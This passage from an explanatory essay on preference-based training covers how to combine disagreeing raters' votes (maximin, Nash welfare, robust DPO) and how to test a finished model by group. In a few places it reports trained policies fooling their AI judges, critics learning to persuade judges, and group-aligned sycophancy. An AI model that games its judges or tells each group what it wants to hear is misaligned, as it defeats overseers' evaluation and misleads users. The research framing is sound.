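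Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a more powerful judge, kept out of training, could substitute for the truth on such tasks. That would make the experiment possible, but Liu and colleagues' trained policy fooled both the training judge and a more powerful hidden gold judge.

Some researchers have trained critics for open-ended writing without any outside check. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic when an AI judge decided that the critic had found a real weakness, that the writer model had followed its advice, and that the relevant part of the text had improved. They then trained the writer to prefer its revised drafts, and repeated the cycle. An 8-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

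This critic helps the writer instead of competing with it, so it has less reason to invent faults. But an AI model also scored the final test, and the result doesn't show whether readers preferred the new texts. An earlier analysis in the same paper shows that a judge's rating of a critique can be a poor guide to whether acting on it helps. Larger critics wrote critiques that an AI judge rated more highly, but on average those critiques hardly improved the revised texts.

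Examples of good work provide a more reliable standard. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to tell real texts from a model's imitations, and rewarded the model when the judge classified its text as real. The judge keeps training, so a trick such as copying the usual length stops working once the judge has been trained on enough imitations that use it. On multiplication and two other tasks with known answers, the method worked about as well as training on the answers themselves, given a capable enough judge and enough training.

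The researchers then had the model write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the titles. Both human scientists and a group of AI evaluators found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading language models. The model can't simply persuade the judge, because the judge has to learn from texts whose origin is known. But the model learns to write abstracts that look real, and these may describe poor research plans. Whoever chooses the examples sets the standard, much like whoever picks a panel of raters.

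For questions of value, it may help to separate out the parts of an objection that somebody can check. Suppose a critic objects to advice about quitting a job. A claim that the advice misstates the notice period can be checked against the user's contract, and a claim that it ignores the user's children can be checked by rereading the conversation. Whether the advice is too encouraging depends on what people want from advice, which only people can answer. Severe raters could be useful as critics who list what might be wrong with an answer, while a more representative group decides how much it matters.

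Such a group would need some protection from the critic. A critic rewarded whenever people accept its objections will learn to persuade them, as the debate critic learned to persuade its judge. A developer could avoid this by never training the critic on the group's verdicts, but a fixed critic has a drawback. In Wu and colleagues' work, the policy soon learned to avoid the faults that the fixed critic looked for.

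## Training and testing for a whole population

Even a representative group of raters will disagree, so the developer still has to decide how to combine their preferences. In the two-group example, people in P prefer the concise answer 80% of the time and people in Q only 30% of the time. Drawing raters fairly from both groups doesn't settle how often the model should be concise.

### What to maximise when groups disagree

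Suppose the model gives the concise answer a share p of the time and the thorough one otherwise. Each group's approval is then:

P's approval = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Q's approval = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

The panel dominated by Q is 20% P, so its average approval is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is highest at p = 0. The users are 70% P, so their average approval is 0.35 + 0.3p, which is highest at p = 1. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the usual form of this second objective, the average of users' utilities minus a KL penalty.

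Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, an idea they take from egalitarian theories of collective choice:

max over policies, min over groups: E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_g is the reward for group g. Without the penalty, this maximin objective is highest at p = 0.5 in the example, where each group's approval is 50%. *TriAlign* (2026) uses a compromise called Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards, so a gain counts for more when it goes to a group with a low reward.

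| Objective | Concise answers | P's approval | Q's approval | All users' approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of the panel dominated by Q | 0% | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| Average approval of users | 100% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash social welfare | 71% | 62% | 42% | 56% |
| A different answer for each group | 100% for P, 0% for Q | 80% | 70% | 77% |

On this question, maximin leaves the model exactly where it started, with each user getting one of two answers by coin toss. A third answer, perhaps a short summary with the details below, might suit both groups better. But voting can miss a compromise that is rarely anybody's first choice, as in the example from Zhao, Dai and Awasthi. They prove that the shortfall can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways the model can answer.

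Distributionally robust training lies between maximising average approval and maximin. The developer assumes that the mix of users could differ from today's by up to some amount, and maximises average approval under the worst mix in that range. If P's share stays above 40% throughout the range, the best policy in the example is to always be concise. Once the range extends below 40%, it jumps to p = 0.5.

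*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO performs worse when preferences in testing differ from those in training, and that two robust versions perform better in that case. It adds that alternating between the two sides, the usual way to solve such max-min problems, is unstable for large language models. *TPO* (2026) extends the approach to simultaneous changes in groups, prompts and preferences.

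The last row of the table requires the model to know who is asking. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for this. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. A chatbot service could work out a user's groups from settings or saved memories. The method needs only one vote per user, and it aims for a policy that serves each group nearly as well as the best fixed way of answering for that group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have got 1.08 times as much value from its best fixed choice as it got from the method. For a method that ignored groups, the figure was 1.28.

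Coffee is a convenient example because nobody is wrong about which coffee they like. An AI can also harmlessly tailor the length of an answer to its reader, but if it tailored the facts, it would be telling each group what that group wants to hear.

### What votes hide

The average approval of 65% in the table reflects how many people approve, but not how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the reward model's input lacks something that affects the votes. This missing information, which they call hidden context, may be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood.

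Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grants takes 1 point from 80% of users and gives 10 points to the other 20%, the average user gains 1.2 points. But 80% of users still prefer answers that leave the grants out, so at β = 0.1 the ideal trained model almost never mentions them.

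Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives on average, which is the Borda count. This matches ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Pell Grants break that condition because they matter a lot to some students and hardly at all to others. No method can always recover average utility from votes alone, however many there are.

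Brodkey and colleagues put a number on the possible loss, using a measure from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained policy delivers. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone votes by a Bradley–Terry formula, the best guarantee any method can give in the worst case is:

distortion ≤ (b/2) · (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

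The constant b measures how reliably people vote for the answer they value more. At b = 2, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 88% of the time, and the limit is 1.31. At b = 5, they do so 99% of the time, and the limit rises to 2.5. The guarantee weakens as voters become more consistent, because someone who always votes the same way reveals nothing about how strong their preference is.

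Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that represents disagreement. For each answer it predicts a range of scores, with a mean μ and a spread σ, instead of a single number. The chance that A beats B is then:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. The researchers also calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, r² was 0.89 and 0.77. When they combined the halves without labeling which was which, r² fell to 0.53, so the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

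In these tests, detecting disagreement helped only when the researchers used it to score answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The two versions that predicted a range of scores did worse, at 31% and 32%, when the researchers used only the mean. When they used the bottom of each answer's range instead, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

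Scoring by the bottom of the range resembles maximin, since an answer that a minority strongly dislikes gets a low score. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but less sense for deciding how long an answer should be. The method also needs comparisons between many answers, because votes on a single pair can't reveal a split.

If the developer knows who belongs to which group, they can also require the reward model to predict every group's votes about equally well, as *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes. This would stop the model from neglecting Q's preferences, but the developer would still have to choose between P and Q.

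### When the least satisfied group becomes the next panel

Maximin training is a game in which one player adjusts the policy and an adversary picks the group that likes it least. A developer could try to do this with feedback rounds by recruiting each new panel from the least satisfied group. This is probably the best case for adversarial selection, because the adversary's job is to find people the model serves badly.

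In the two-group example, suppose the first panel comes from P, and each round trains the model as far as possible on that round's votes alone. The model becomes fully concise (p = 1), which leaves Q at 0.3. The next panel therefore comes from Q, and the model becomes fully thorough (p = 0), which leaves P at 0.2. The third panel comes from P again, and the model keeps swinging between the two extremes however many rounds the developer runs.

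If the developer kept both versions and picked one at random for each request, each group's approval would be 0.5, the maximin value. Releasing only the last checkpoint would leave one group at 0.3 or 0.2, depending on which panel came last.

Keeping the votes from earlier rounds also works. For example, every round could add the same number of votes to a pool, and the developer could retrain the original model on the whole pool with β = 0.1.

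| Round | New panel | P's share of all votes so far | Concise answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P | 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | Q | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | Q | 33% | 21% |
| 4 | P | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | Q | 40% | 50% |

The swings continue after round 5 but shrink as the pool grows. From about the hundredth round, the share of concise answers stays within three percentage points of 50%. The pool settles at 40% P because the vote is tied there. Choosing a new panel each round therefore approximates robust training only if the developer keeps the earlier rounds, either as votes or as checkpoints.

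In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) build this memory into training by giving each group a weight. After each step, their method multiplies the sampled group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with its loss, a measure of how badly the policy fits the group's votes. A group that the policy has fit badly over many steps therefore keeps a high weight even after one good step. They prove that when the policy's parameters are averaged over T steps, its worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

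The proof covers simple policies, such as a language model with only its last layer trained, and applies to the average over all steps, but the algorithm as written returns the last policy. Averaging parameters also differs from picking a checkpoint at random. In the example with β = 0.1, averaging the log-odds of the two extreme models would produce a model that is concise 94% of the time.

MaxMin-RLHF retains less from earlier updates. Each update uses only the group that is worst off at that moment, and the method also returns the last policy. Because the updates are small, the policy need not swing as widely as it would if a developer trained it to completion in each round.

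#### What a KL penalty changes

A strong KL penalty makes the swings smaller. If every round restarts from the original model and β is 1, training on P alone gives 80% concise answers and training on Q alone gives 30%. In both cases, approval in the less satisfied group is 38%. With β = 0.1, which is already at the high end of the usual range, the model still swings almost all the way. If each round starts from the previous policy and measures the penalty from it, the earlier panels keep some influence, but the swings continue. For example, the share of concise answers is nearly 100% after one round with P, 99.5% after a first round with Q, and 4% after a second.

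The penalty also pulls the compromise toward the original model's habits. The example doesn't show this because the original model already gives each answer half the time. If the original model were concise 90% of the time and the developer used approval itself as the reward, maximin would still give 50% concise answers with β = 0.1. With β = 0.5 it would give 80%, leaving Q at 38%.

### Results on language models

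The tests so far use small models and mostly simulated groups. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters with contrasting tastes and trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, the ordinary reward model predicted the majority's votes 72% of the time and the minority's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Across three pairs of groups, the policy trained with maximin beat the original model in 54 to 58% of comparisons for one group and 56 to 60% for the other. Policies trained on the ten-to-one mix won only 45 to 46% for the minority. That comparison overstates the gain from maximin, because the maximin policy seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Ordinary training on an equal mix reached 52 to 54% for the second group, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 2 to 8 points. The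 test had only 50 prompts, too few to measure a gain of that size reliably.

The number of raters in the worst-off group also matters. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that maximin needed the minority to supply about 20% of the data before the minority came close to parity with the majority. Maximin is meant to help the minority, but with few ratings from that group it can estimate their preferences only roughly. Their alternative uses data from all raters to learn which qualities matter in an answer, then estimates separately how much each group cares about them.

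When a simulated minority supplied 1% of the votes on film reviews, sharing information raised its score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences. On mathematics problems, sharing information also improved results when the minority supplied 10% or less of the votes, but worsened them at 15% and 20%. It seems most useful when a group supplies too few votes to represent its preferences on its own.

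Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compare rewards with and without memory most directly. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match how different groups answer opinion surveys. One reward was the average across groups, and another counted only the worst-served group. Their method keeps a running score for each group, weighted 80% to the old score and 20% to the newest result, and gives more weight to groups with low scores. A group whose score is 0.05 below another's gets about 1.65 times as much weight.

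On a survey covering many countries, this method had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models. Training only on the worst-served group scored lower, even for that group. Results on a survey of Americans were more mixed. For the smallest model, training only on the worst-served group gave a clearly better average in one task (0.82 against 0.78).

These results fit the alternating-panel example, but they don't isolate the effect of memory, because the method also lets every group contribute at every step. A model trained on survey data stood in for the groups, and the trained models only predicted or ranked multiple-choice answers. Srewa and colleagues leave having models write longer text to future work.

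Training equally for each group doesn't guarantee equal results either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the same training budget improved the match with Democrats more than with Republicans, and with women more than with men, on all four models tested. It found no reliable gap by education or income.

A mixture can also help without further training. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena to choose among finished models, grouping voters by the language of their prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best choice for the average voter, but a random mixture of it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 was best for protecting the worst-off language group. On votes held back for testing, more protection raised the worst-off group's win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the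 best-served groups.

### Vetoes and group boundaries

The maximin choice does not depend on group size. If Q were only 1% of users, p would still be 0.5 in the example, and average approval would be 50% instead of the 79.5% that an always concise model would get. Giving a tiny group this much influence may be right when the group faces serious harm, but it is hard to defend when the group merely likes longer answers. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average.

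A simpler compromise is to maximise average approval subject to a minimum for every group. With a minimum of 40%, the model in the example would be concise 75% of the time. Approval would be 40% for Q, 65% for P and 57.5% across all users. The developer still has to justify the minimum, but other people can see and dispute it.

Somebody also has to define the groups. Suppose the developer divides users by country, and each country has the same 70–30 mix of P and Q. Every country then prefers the concise answer 65% of the time, so maximin makes the model fully concise and Q's dissatisfaction never shows up. If the groups are too small, almost any answer will displease one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid naming groups by sorting raters according to their votes, but the developer still has to choose how many groups to look for. Their method sorted simulated raters perfectly, but those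 raters had sharply different tastes, which made them much easier to sort than real people.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group looks worst off. The developer therefore has to fix a common starting point, for example by setting each group's average score for the same reference answers to zero. Otherwise, maximin may keep favouring a group just because its scores start lower. The same could happen with absolute ratings if one group is harder to please. Severity cancels out in ordinary pairwise training, but under maximin it can give a group more influence. Raters can also exploit maximin on purpose, since Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof.

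### A test for the finished model

Whatever objective the developer chooses, someone should test the resulting model with people who had no part in training. The developer should choose one checkpoint before this test, because the scores used to select it are partly luck. Raters drawn at random from the model's users then compare the checkpoint's answers with the current model's on real requests, without knowing which is which. The developer should write down the groups, the measures and the conditions for release before anyone votes.

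#### How many votes

Suppose the new model would win 55% of votes if every user took part. The number of votes needed to distinguish this from 50% is:

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Ties don't count toward the total. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

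| True win rate | Votes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

The formula assumes independent votes. If each rater casts ten votes and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, the test needs about 1,490 votes from 149 people to be as informative as the number of independent votes the formula gives.

#### Results by group

An overall win rate can hide a group that is worse off. *MixDPO* (2026) found this on two datasets of human votes, where under-represented education groups tended to fall below the average. AI judges can't replace asking each group. In simulations by Sprejer and colleagues, the combined scores of ten AI judges explained 69% of the variation in ratings from a simulated student but only 44% for a simulated child.

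A random sample of 780 users would include about 234 people from Q. If Q's true win rate were 55%, the test would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting it. It makes more sense to recruit 780 people from each group and weight the results 70–30 to estimate the overall rate. Large reversals are much easier to detect. A fully concise model would win only 30% of Q's decisive votes, and about 50 votes from Q would usually be enough to show that something was wrong.

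The more groups a developer tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With ten groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A stricter threshold corrects for this but raises the number of votes needed to about 1,330 per group. Finding no significant loss in a group of 30 raters is only weak evidence that there is no loss. To show that a group's win rate is above 45% when it is really 50%, the developer needs about 620 votes from that group.

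#### Style, checking and separate tests

The developer should report win rates with and without an adjustment for length and formatting. If a model's lead disappears after the adjustment, raters can compare versions rewritten to the same length, which helps show whether the extra text was useful or just looked thorough.

Some raters should also have the time, sources and tools to check an answer before they vote. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to training, by collecting feedback after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome of the model's advice. It reports that the resulting models served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. To test a new model, developers could have one set of raters vote at once and another vote after checking. If the new model wins 58% of the quick votes and 47% of the checked ones, its answers are more appealing than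 useful. Detecting a five-point gap between the two sets takes nearly 1,600 votes in each, so developers may want to save this check for medical, legal or financial questions, where mistakes can do serious harm.

Safety and factual accuracy need their own tests with their own pass marks, so that a popular style can't make up for a dangerous answer. These tests also need to be large, because a model that passes 300 harmful requests without a failure could still fail about one in 100. Developers might then release a model only if it has a higher overall win rate, there is evidence that no group has lost more than five points, and it passes every safety and factual test.
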